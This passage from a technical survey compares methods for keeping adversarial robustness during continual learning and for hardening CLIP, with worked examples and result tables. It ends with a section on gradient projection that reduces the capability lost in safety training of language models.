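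Suppose there are 100 stored images of each of two old classes and 5,000 images of each of two new ones. If we leave out $\alpha_i$, the program subtracts about 4.6 from the old logits and 0.7 from the new ones. The difference of 3.9 divides the odds of "cat" against "truck" by 50. In the attacked truck picture, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.6 to about 0.03, and the downward pressure on the "cat" logit falls by the same amount. For a stored cat image, the adjustment makes the new classes look more probable, so training lowers their logits more strongly.

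The network has outputs for all ten classes from the start, including those still unseen. For the unseen classes, the program subtracts the average of the other adjustments.

The remedy also selects which images to store. Training already requires ten rounds of PGD on each image, and the program counts how many of these rounds fool the network. It then stores a random selection of the images with a count below five. This is meant to leave out unusual images near the boundary between classes, which a small store would otherwise overrepresent.

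The table shows the effect of the whole remedy on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack for robust accuracy.

| Defence | Stored images | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 200 | 28.18% | 35.68% | 16.94% | 18.16% |
| TRADES | 200 | 22.42% | 43.34% | 15.53% | 18.35% |
| Plain adversarial training | 5,120 | 61.88% | 64.34% | 26.69% | 30.49% |
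| TRADES | 5,120 | 20.36% | 39.80% | 16.18% | 21.98% |

The remedy helped in every case, but its gains of about 20 points with TRADES were over a very weak baseline. With 5,120 stored images, TRADES did worse than with 200, and barely better than a network that can recognise only the last two classes. Poor settings could explain this.

Most of the improvement came from adjusting the logits. With TRADES and 200 stored images, adjusting the logits of old and current classes raised clean accuracy from 22.42% to 37.88%. Selecting the stored images lowered clean accuracy slightly, to 37.45%, but added 1.2 points of robust accuracy against PGD. Adjusting the logits of future classes too raised clean accuracy to 43.34%, but forgetting rose from 10 to 33 points because the network had learned the new tasks better and so had more to forget.

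### Double Gradient Projection

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents a gradient projection method for developers who cannot keep old images. It extends GPM, which keeps the network's outputs on old images roughly constant. With GPM, those outputs can still become more sensitive to small changes in the pixels, which an attacker can exploit.

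Suppose a layer has one output and weights $(3, 1, 1)$. An old image gives it the input $(1, 2, 0)$, so its output is 5. Brightening one pixel by a small amount $t$ changes the layer's input by $(0, 0, t)$ and its output by $t$. An update then adds $(2, -1, 4)$ to the weights, making them $(5, 0, 5)$. The output on the unaltered image is still 5, so GPM allows the update. But the same change to the pixel now moves the output by $5t$, so an attacker needs only a fifth of the change in brightness to have the same effect as before.

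Double Gradient Projection (DGP) therefore adds a condition on the gradient. Let $h$ be a layer's input for an old image, and let the matrix $J$ describe how $h$ responds to each pixel. A weight change $\Delta W$ must satisfy

$$\Delta W\,h = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta W\,J = 0.$$

In the example, the condition on $J$ removes the last entry of the update and leaves $(2, -1, 0)$. The new weights, $(5, 0, 1)$, keep the output of 5 and the original sensitivity to the pixel.

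If both conditions hold at every layer, the chain rule implies that the network's outputs on old images and their gradients with respect to the pixels stay the same. This preserves defences that work by making those gradients small. Ru and colleagues mainly used input gradient regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss equal to the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. They also tested adversarial training with FGSM.

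DGP's protection is local to the old images. When an old image $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the network's output is roughly $f(x) + J_f\,\delta$, where $J_f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the image. DGP preserves both $f(x)$ and $J_f$, but an attack that makes larger changes to the pixels can also exploit the curvature of $f$, which this first-order estimate omits.

#### Finding the protected directions

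DGP stores two sets of directions after each task. Like GPM, it first applies singular value decomposition to each layer's inputs $h$ and keeps the main directions. It then applies the same decomposition to a matrix built from the gradients $J$ and adds the main directions not already stored. Later updates must be perpendicular to both sets.

The gradient matrix would have a row for every pixel value of every image, or 307,200 rows for 100 CIFAR images. To save time, Ru and colleagues add up the rows for each image, which leaves 100.

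The sum describes how the layer responds when all pixels brighten equally, but an attacker brightens some pixels and darkens others. Suppose an output's gradients at two pixels are 0.1 and 0.1, and later training changes them to 5 and −4.8. The sum is still 0.2, so the shortcut detects no change. But an attacker who can change each pixel by ε could previously move the output by 0.2ε, and can now move it by 9.8ε. In the experiments, the full gradients on the first task's images changed relatively slowly under DGP, so the shortcut seems to work better in practice than in this worst case.

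The gradient condition also rules out any change to the first layer. That layer receives the pixels directly, so $J$ is the identity matrix and $\Delta W J = 0$ means $\Delta W = 0$. Ru and colleagues found that freezing the first layer seriously limited later learning, so they gave each task its own first layer, both in their method and in the competing methods.

#### Results against other continual learning methods

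The table shows results after all ten tasks, with input gradient regularisation as the defence in every case. Each MNIST task shuffles the pixels in a different way, and each CIFAR-100 task has ten of the 100 classes. AutoAttack used ε = 20 on MNIST and ε = 2 on CIFAR-100, while PGD used ε = 4 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
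|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8% | 14.1% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 84.9% | 39.4% | 30.5% | 12.6% | 23.2% |
| A-GEM | 48.4% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| GEM | 96.4% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| OGD | 46.8% | 19.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% | 14.1% |
| GPM | 97.2% | 70.4% | 53.7% | 34.4% | 36.6% |
| DGP | 97.6% | 81.6% | 48.0% | 36.6% | 39.2% |

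GEM can preserve clean accuracy while losing the defence. On MNIST, its clean accuracy was almost the same as GPM's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 12.1%. GEM's constraint uses the loss on stored clean images, which doesn't measure sensitivity to attack. Testing with PGD missed most of this weakness, since GEM still had 75.5% accuracy against PGD with twice the limit.

GPM alone preserved much of the defence, although it has no condition on the gradient. Compared with GPM, DGP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11 points on MNIST but by only about two on CIFAR-100, where it also lowered clean accuracy by almost six points. Ru and colleagues suggest that storing two sets of directions leaves less room to learn. This seems to explain about half of the lost clean accuracy, since accuracy on each CIFAR-100 task just after training was about three points lower with DGP than with GPM.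 Later forgetting accounted for the rest.

When the stored directions fill the available space, DGP discards the least important ones so that the model can keep learning. This weakens the protection for earlier tasks.

The attacks were weak, with AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 limited to a quarter of the usual ε. Ru and colleagues chose smaller limits because at the usual strength every method, including DGP, lost much of its robustness on a task after learning two or three more. Their FGSM results on CIFAR-100 also look wrong. An attack should lower accuracy, but DGP has 67.2% accuracy under FGSM and 48.0% on clean images, and ordinary training shows an even larger reversal.

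DGP makes sense only after a defence is in place. It would be a poor choice for hardening an undefended classifier, because hardening has to change how the network's outputs respond to pixels in the old images, and the gradient condition prevents that change.

### FLAIR

FLAIR preserves sensitivity through distillation instead of constraining the weights. Cho, Lee and Kim introduced it in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (2025) for networks that must choose among all classes seen so far without being told which task an input belongs to.

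Like Mi and colleagues, the FLAIR paper points out that attacks on new images often raise the logits of old classes. The classification loss then lowers those logits, while distillation penalises changes to them. FLAIR avoids this conflict by applying the classification loss only to the outputs for new classes and distillation only to the outputs for old ones.

A further loss term preserves the network's response to attack. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, let $\Delta f = f(x') - f(x)$ be the change in the outputs. The term penalises the difference between $\Delta f$ in the current network and in a frozen copy of the previous one. For example, if an attack lowers the cat logit from 5 to 4.8 in the previous network but from 5 to 2 in the current one, the term penalises the difference between a fall of 0.2 and a fall of 3. Distillation on clean images alone would miss this difference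 because both logits are 5 before the attack.

A Taylor expansion connects this term to the gradient and curvature of the outputs:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_x\,\delta,$$

where $\delta = x' - x$ and $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. In an earlier version of the work, *Class Incremental Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Cho and colleagues argue that matching $\Delta f$ makes both the gradient and the curvature match. This does not follow, because errors in the two terms can cancel, and each image tests only one direction $\delta$. But that direction comes from an attack on the current network, so it is more relevant to the defence than the uniform brightening that DGP's shortcut protects.

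The table compares methods on CIFAR-10, again split into five tasks. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 8. TABA, from *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023), is also meant to prevent the loss of robustness through forgetting. FLAIR+ adds stronger random alterations to the training images.

| Method | Clean, no stored images | Robust | Clean, 2,000 stored images | Robust |
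|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 18.98% | 16.27% | 52.73% | 23.86% |
| Adversarial distillation (AdaAD) | 18.89% | 16.17% | 52.06% | 27.10% |
| Learning without Forgetting, multi-class version | 40.24% | 14.77% | – | – |
| TABA | – | – | 59.94% | 24.18% |
| FLAIR | 43.64% | 17.02% | 63.81% | 27.65% |
| FLAIR+ | 44.22% | 20.46% | 61.29% | 30.06% |

Average robust accuracy can hide complete forgetting of earlier tasks. Without stored images, plain adversarial training scored almost as well as FLAIR under AutoAttack, but it resisted attacks only on the last two classes. Its robust accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 72 points after the network learned them, compared with 22 for FLAIR.

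The extra alterations contributed more to robust accuracy than the term that preserves $\Delta f$. Without stored images, the separated distillation and the $\Delta f$ term each gave about 16% under AutoAttack alone. Together they gave 17.02%, and adding the alterations raised this to 20.46%. The competing methods were trained without these alterations, so plain FLAIR, which also omits them, is the fairer comparison. Its advantage is clearer on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, where it reached 13.45% and the best competing method reached 8.68%.

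Cho and colleagues measured how much the gradients on each old task had changed by the end of training. Adding the $\Delta f$ term reduced the average change from 0.964 to 0.582 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.561 to 0.492 on CIFAR-100.

FLAIR's results on CIFAR-100 are far below DGP's, but DGP was tested against weaker attacks and had a separate classifier for each task. Knowing the task raised clean accuracy from 28% to 84% in experiments by Mi and colleagues, so this difference in testing alone could outweigh any difference between the methods. On CIFAR-10, both FLAIR and the method by Mi and colleagues score at least 15 points lower in clean accuracy and about 20 points lower in robust accuracy than joint adversarial training.

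### Certified defences and language models

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) aims to preserve a mathematical guarantee instead of accuracy against particular attacks. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns a short vector for each task into a classifier for that task. A penalty discourages changes to the weights the hypernetwork generates for old tasks.

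SHIELD obtains the guarantee by calculating how low and how high each logit could go if every pixel moved by up to ε. The margin is the lowest possible logit of the correct class minus the highest possible logit of any other class. If the margin is positive, no attack within ε can succeed.

Krukowski and colleagues state that the guarantee survives an update if no logit changes by more than half the margin. At worst, the correct class then loses half the margin and another class gains half, which does not reverse their order. However, their formula measures the change only on the unaltered image. As in the three-weight example, an update can leave that output unchanged and still make it much more sensitive to the pixels. The condition is sufficient only if it covers the possible outputs for every altered image within ε.

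They criticise DGP for having to store large amounts of gradient information for each task. This overstates how much DGP stores in the long term, because DGP, like GPM, never stores more directions for a layer than the layer has inputs. Collecting the gradients after each task may still take a lot of memory.

Other recent work uses adversarial training to reduce ordinary forgetting. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, fine-tuned small adapters in the language model Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks, including news classification and summarisation. Their method, AdvCL, shifts the numerical representations of the input words in the direction that raises the loss and trains on the shifted versions. It also trains on inputs shifted towards the previous task's average representation, and discourages representations from moving too close to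 the current task's average.

The full method raised average performance from 55.21 to 56.64 and reduced forgetting from 3.42 to 1.50 points. These differences are small for tests with only 200 examples per task. Joint training scored 52.92, less than ordinary training in sequence, so it was not a reliable upper limit. The reduction in forgetting still conflicts with the CIFAR-10 finding that adversarial training speeds up forgetting. One possible reason is that the adapters left most of the model's weights unchanged, so there was little forgetting for adversarial training to make worse.

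## Hardening the image-text model CLIP

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, can label photographs with any classes a user writes down, so a developer who hardens it can test only a small part of what it might lose. The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of classes, which lets a developer test how hardening affected every class.

### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for text. To classify an image, a program writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat". It then picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding, meaning the smallest angle between the two. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the dataset being classified.

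Suppose embeddings have only three entries, and "cat" is at (1, 0, 0), "dog" is at (0, 1, 0), and a photograph is at (0.8, 0.6, 0). These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the inner product. The photograph's similarity is 0.8 to "cat" and 0.6 to "dog", so CLIP labels it a cat. If the user adds "fox", at (0, 0, 1), the label stays the same.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text but did not release them (Xing, Wang and colleagues, *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, 2026). Other developers who harden CLIP therefore can't replay this data or use joint training on it to measure forgetting. They also don't know which classes users will ask for. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the goal as a low average loss under attack over classification tasks the developer has never seen.

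### What TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT hold fixed

Three well-known methods fine-tune only the image encoder, usually on ImageNet. In the formulas below, $x$ is an image with label $y$, and $z$ is its attacked version. The encoder being trained is $\phi$, and the frozen original is $\phi_0$. CLIP computes the probability of class $k$, written $p_\phi(k \mid x)$, from the cosine similarities.

TeCoA, the earliest method, is ordinary adversarial training with ImageNet's class names as the texts:

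$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log p_\phi(y \mid z).$$

It holds only the text encoder fixed, so nothing keeps the image embeddings near their old values. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss depends only on similarities to the ImageNet texts, so embeddings can shift badly relative to other texts. Suppose hardening on "cat" and "dog" moves the photograph in the example to (0.60, 0.40, 0.69). Its similarity to "cat" still exceeds its similarity to "dog" by 0.2, so the probabilities of these two classes haven't changed. But if a user adds "fox" as a class, the model now answers "fox".

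FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses no labels or texts. It ties the embedding of the attacked image to the original embedding of the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x)\|^2.$$

In the example, this loss would be 0.56 even without an attack, so FARE would resist the shift towards "fox". Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's embedding moves by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2d$ divided by the length of the embedding. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The bound covers every text, but it helps only on images whose embeddings stay close to the originals, and FARE trains them to do so only on ImageNet images.

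PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, adds two penalties to TeCoA's loss:

$$L_{\text{PMG}} = -\log p_\phi(y \mid z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,p_{\phi_0}(\cdot \mid z)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

PMG-AFT's first penalty keeps the model's output on an attacked image close to the original model's output on the same image. The second keeps it close to the current model's output on the clean image. Like FARE, PMG-AFT is a form of distillation, similar to the methods for updating a deployed classifier. The original CLIP has almost no resistance to attacks, so its output on an attacked image may be a poor target for the first penalty.

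Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared the methods on 16 datasets in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on ImageNet and used ε = 2 for both training and testing. The table's first three columns show clean accuracy on single datasets, and the last two show averages over all 16.

| Model | ImageNet | Food101 (dishes) | Stanford Cars | Average clean | Average robust |
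|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.89% | 83.51% | 58.62% | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| TeCoA | 55.66% | 41.83% | 25.28% | 49.20% | 26.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 61.19% | 52.50% | 32.75% | 54.08% | 31.99% |
| FARE | 56.87% | 64.72% | 48.71% | 57.09% | 29.34% |

PMG-AFT lost less than a point on ImageNet but 31 points on Food101. FARE lost more on ImageNet but much less on classifying dishes and cars, which fits the argument that tying embeddings protects classes outside the training labels. Forgetting may not be the only reason for the large losses, because telling similar dishes or cars apart may depend more on fine detail, which an attacker can easily disturb.

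FARE also has an advantage in systems built on CLIP, such as LLaVA-1.5, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model to describe images and answer questions about them. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with a hardened one and left the rest unchanged. Its average score on four captioning and question-answering datasets fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE and to 55.2 with TeCoA, both trained with ε = 4. Under attack at the same limit, LLaVA scored 26.3 with FARE, 24.0 with TeCoA and 1.0 with the original encoder. TeCoA may do worse partly because its training uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. Training can therefore change the length freely, even though LLaVA's language model depends on it.

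### Which changes each penalty can detect

Cui and colleagues explain the difference between tying embeddings and tying outputs by the directions in which an embedding can drift. Let $d$ be the drift from the original clean embedding, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. Tying embeddings penalises $\|d\|^2$, which counts every direction equally. For small drifts, tying outputs to the original model's clean outputs penalises approximately

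$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\langle s_i - s_j,\, d\rangle^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, $p_i$ is the probability the original model gives it, and $\tau$ is a constant from CLIP's training. This penalty detects only drift that changes the similarity to one training text relative to another, and it gives little weight to texts the original model considers unlikely. In the example, the drift towards "fox" is perpendicular to the difference between "cat" and "dog", so the penalty is zero.

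The paper's method, TRAG, tries to protect many directions in the embedding space, with more weight on those that matter for meaning. It measures how each known text's embedding responds to small changes in the numerical representations of its words. It then penalises drift in the image embeddings most strongly along the directions in which the text embedding moves most, even if no training label lies along them.

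TRAG had the highest average clean accuracy (59.60%) and robust accuracy (35.09%) in the comparison. Part of its gain comes from ImageNet, where fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to 71.16%. On the other 15 datasets, its average clean accuracy was about 1.7 points above FARE's but seven points below the original model's.

### Hidden losses on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 natural photographs, all from ImageNet classes, that standard classifiers get wrong. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested hardened versions of a larger CLIP model on this set and on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in unusual places. The last column of the table gives robust accuracy at ε = 4, measured on 1,000 images.

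| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | – |
| TeCoA, trained with ε = 2 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 35.7% |
| TeCoA, trained with ε = 4 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| FARE, trained with ε = 4 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 35.4% |
| OpenCLIP, undefended | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.9% | – |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

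TeCoA and FARE lost only 0.6 and 4.7 points on ImageNet at ε = 4, but they lost 51 and 47 points on ImageNet-A. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet causes severe overfitting because its images are not diverse enough. They did not test this by fine-tuning the same model on broader data.

Another possible reason is that ImageNet-A contains only difficult photographs, so any general weakening of the model would probably show up there first. The original CLIP also does unusually well on ImageNet-A. OpenCLIP, an undefended model of the same size trained on a public dataset, scores only 2.7 points lower on ImageNet but 24 points lower on ImageNet-A.

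### Adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning instead of fine-tuning an existing one. They used DataComp-1B, a very large collection of web images, with both original and machine-written captions. They trained in three stages, with larger images and stronger attacks as training progressed, and used about 5.8 billion image samples in total. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. FARE's two passes through ImageNet use less than a two-thousandth as many samples, and Schlarmann and colleagues estimated that they require about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training.

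ΔCLIP nearly matched the original CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet and was far more robust than TeCoA or FARE. On Stanford Cars, its accuracy under attack was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE. But it scored 25 points below the original CLIP on ImageNet-A, and its clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was 37.8%, compared with 62.6% for the original.

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from diverse data, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the TeCoA and FARE models, works on larger images and was trained on a different dataset. The comparison also lacks an undefended model with ΔCLIP's design and data, which would show how much adversarial training reduced accuracy. Because ΔCLIP is a new model with new embeddings, the researchers had to retrain LLaVA to use it, whereas FARE's encoder can replace the original directly.

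### Fine-tuning on web images and their texts

AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, is a cheaper way to test broader data. Xing and colleagues collected a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public list of web images, using only entries whose links still worked. They attacked the images and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with the loss that CLIP originally trained on. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s_{ij}$ the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, that loss is

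$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term rewards the model for matching each image to its own text among all the texts in the batch, and the second for matching each text to its own image. The attack changes all the images in a batch together to make this matching fail.

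The table gives averages over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at ε = 1. The versions with a penalty train the model to keep its embeddings, outputs or both close to the original model's, and also to keep those for attacked images close to its own for clean images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
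| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| TeCoA, embeddings tied | 52.31% | 32.94% |
| TeCoA, outputs tied (PMG-AFT) | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| TeCoA, both tied | 54.22% | 33.88% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, embeddings tied | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| AdvFLYP, outputs tied | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| AdvFLYP, both tied | 55.84% | 37.74% |

Without any penalty, AdvFLYP beat TeCoA by about three points on both clean and robust accuracy. With both penalties, it had the best robust accuracy in the table and lost 6.2 points of clean accuracy. FARE lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy but was much easier to attack.

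FARE's low robustness here may come from how Xing and colleagues trained it. They trained against a two-step attack, while the original FARE experiments used ten steps. In Cui and colleagues' comparison at the same ε, FARE had 38.66% robust accuracy, slightly more than TeCoA's 38.43%. Cui and colleagues used different datasets from Xing and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare directly.

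AutoAttack also exposed a serious weakness in TGA-ZSR, a method that preserves which parts of an image the model attends to for a given text. Its robust accuracy was 37.93% against ten-round PGD but 0.07% against AutoAttack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reported 10.3% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at ε = 4, compared with 21.8% for TeCoA.

### How much narrow data explains

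Fine-tuning CLIP on narrow data can reduce its accuracy even without attacks. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 unaltered images from either ImageNet or the web. After training on ImageNet, average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets fell from 62.03% to 60.46%, although accuracy on ImageNet rose by more than seven points. After training on web images and their texts, the average barely changed, at 62.14%.

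That 1.6-point loss is much smaller than TeCoA's 10.7-point loss, though the two aren't strictly comparable because TeCoA's run used more images and a higher learning rate. But AdvFLYP still lost 7.8 points when trained on broad data, which suggests that most of the loss comes from training on attacked images rather than from ImageNet's narrowness.

The ImageNet-A results support the same conclusion. In Xing and colleagues' tests on a smaller CLIP model, clean accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 29.71% to 12.32% with PMG-AFT and to 13.32% with AdvFLYP and both penalties. AdvFLYP's broader data recovered only one of the 17 points lost with PMG-AFT. A million pairs may be too few, since going from 100,000 pairs to a million raised clean accuracy from 53.66% to 55.84% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.79% to 37.74%.

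The texts may matter more than the images for robustness. When Xing and colleagues used CLIP's original loss on ImageNet with class names as the texts, the results were about the same as TeCoA's. When they instead paired each ImageNet image with a machine-written description and added both penalties, robust accuracy reached 36.93%. This closed about four-fifths of the gap between PMG-AFT and the full AdvFLYP method without using web images. They did not report clean accuracy for this version, so it is unclear whether descriptions also reduce forgetting.

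Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen explain why descriptions might help. An attack on the class name reduces the image's similarity to that name more than its similarity to a full description, so training against the attack does less to protect the rest of the scene. In their measurements, TeCoA's attack on the class name cut the average similarity to the name from 0.285 to 0.120, but the similarity to a description only from 0.313 to 0.203. An attack on the description cut the similarity to the description to 0.100. Their method, QT-AFT, combines descriptions with FARE's loss, but in Cui and colleagues' comparison it was only half a point more robust than FARE and one point less accurate on clean images.

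### The disagreement over tying embeddings

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that tying embeddings improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, while tying outputs improved both. Xing and colleagues obtained a similar result with TeCoA, where tying embeddings added about a point to each measure, but nothing when outputs were also tied. With AdvFLYP, however, tying embeddings raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points, and tying outputs raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The two groups agree about TeCoA but disagree over whether the finding applies to other kinds of hardening.

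Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web images distort embeddings more than attacks on ImageNet class names, so a penalty on embeddings has more damage to prevent. In their measurements, the angle between the embeddings of clean and attacked images averaged about 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 7 in AdvFLYP and 6 in AdvFLYP with both penalties. They did not report the angle for TeCoA, so these measurements don't test their explanation.

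The choice of target embedding for the penalty may also matter. FARE ties embeddings even on ImageNet, and it kept more clean accuracy than any other hardened model in the table. Its target is the original model's embedding of the clean image, whereas Xing and colleagues use the original model's embedding of the attacked image, which the attack may already have distorted. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) also uses embeddings of attacked images and argues that they stabilise training. None of these comparisons changes only the target, so they don't test its effect directly.

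### Choosing reference data for CLIP

ImageNet would be poor reference data for a gradient constraint. TeCoA with ε = 2 raised the larger CLIP model's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 38 points. If the clean ImageNet loss fell too, GEM's constraint would probably have corrected few of the updates that caused this drop. A better reference set would contain images and texts unlike those used for hardening, and the developer would need to test the result on a separate set not used in training.

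No published study appears to have tried a gradient constraint for hardening CLIP. Cui and colleagues use a penalty to constrain the directions in which embeddings move, rather than gradients, but the rest of the loss can outweigh this penalty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues discuss limiting how far the weights move, by averaging old and new weights or penalising the distance between them. They expect this to work less well than constraining the model's features, because it isn't designed to improve robustness on unseen datasets.

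The choice of reference loss would matter as much as the choice of images. One option is the distance between the new and original embeddings of clean images. This needs no labels, but its gradient is exactly zero before hardening starts, so it could not constrain the first update. CLIP's original loss on web pairs would usually have a non-zero gradient from the start, but it depends on which pairs are in the same batch. Using the gradients of individual image-text similarities, as in OGD, would avoid both problems, but a developer would have to choose which of the countless possible texts to protect.

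## Safety training of language models with projected gradients

Developers train language models further so that they refuse harmful requests, and this safety training can make the models worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers call the lost performance the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

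where $\Phi$ is the model's utility, meaning its score on a set of harmless tasks, before and after safety training. Forgetting can cause such a loss, but Sun and colleagues also list poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and sensitive benchmarks as possible causes.

The amount of general ability a model loses in safety training varies a lot. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of safety training on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. When safety labels determined which answer was better, DPO lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.44% to 62.55%.

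A small loss of capability is a good result only if the model has also become safer. Qwen lost only one point, but its safety training had failed. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that it answered harmfully rose from 13.83% to 18.33%. Another method, W-DOOR, cut that share to 0.51% but lowered Qwen's maths accuracy from 81.65% to 57.85%.

### How OGPSA changes the update

Sun and colleagues' method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), protects a model's performance on a few hundred harmless examples. They used 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests with rated answers, to represent helpfulness. Another 200 came from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, to represent truthfulness. Training works as follows:

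1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch from each reference set.
2. As in OGD, convert these gradients into perpendicular directions, here scaled to length 1. If the second gradient adds almost no new direction, leave it out.
3. At each training step, compute the safety gradient $g$ and subtract the parts along these directions to get $z$.
4. Update the weights with $z$.
5. After every $K$ steps, return to step 1 and recompute the reference gradients at the current weights.

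Like OGD and unlike GEM, OGPSA also removes parts of the update that would improve performance on the reference data. Suppose a model has three weights, the reference gradients are $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$, and the safety gradient is $(-1, 2, 4)$. The safety gradient conflicts with the first reference gradient but agrees with the second. The table shows the first-order change in each loss for a step size of 0.1.

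| Vector used for the update | Safety loss | First reference loss | Second reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, (−1, 2, 4) | −2.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| GEM, (0, 2, 4) | −2.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| OGPSA, (0, 0, 4) | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

GEM's rule does better here on safety and the second reference loss. OGPSA's rule might be the safer choice when the reference gradients are many steps old and the sign of a small inner product is unreliable, but Sun and colleagues did not compare the two rules.

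### What the proposition guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions of length 1 that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, OGPSA's direction, opposite to $z$, lowers the safety loss fastest. The proof splits $g$ into $z$ and a combination of the reference gradients. Any allowed direction $v$ is perpendicular to the reference gradients, so $\langle g, v\rangle = \langle z, v\rangle$, which is most negative when $v$ points directly away from $z$.

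The proposition compares OGPSA only with directions that leave the reference losses unchanged. GEM's rule also allows directions that lower those losses, and some of these reduce the safety loss faster than OGPSA's direction. In the example, the safety loss falls by 4.47 per unit of movement along GEM's vector and by 4 along OGPSA's.

The guarantee is also local, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Curvature can make a finite step raise the reference losses, and the reference gradients go out of date between refreshes. Even if the reference losses stayed constant, scores on other tasks could change. The proof also assumes an ordinary gradient step, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately and mixes in earlier gradients. A projected gradient can therefore still produce a step that raises a reference loss.

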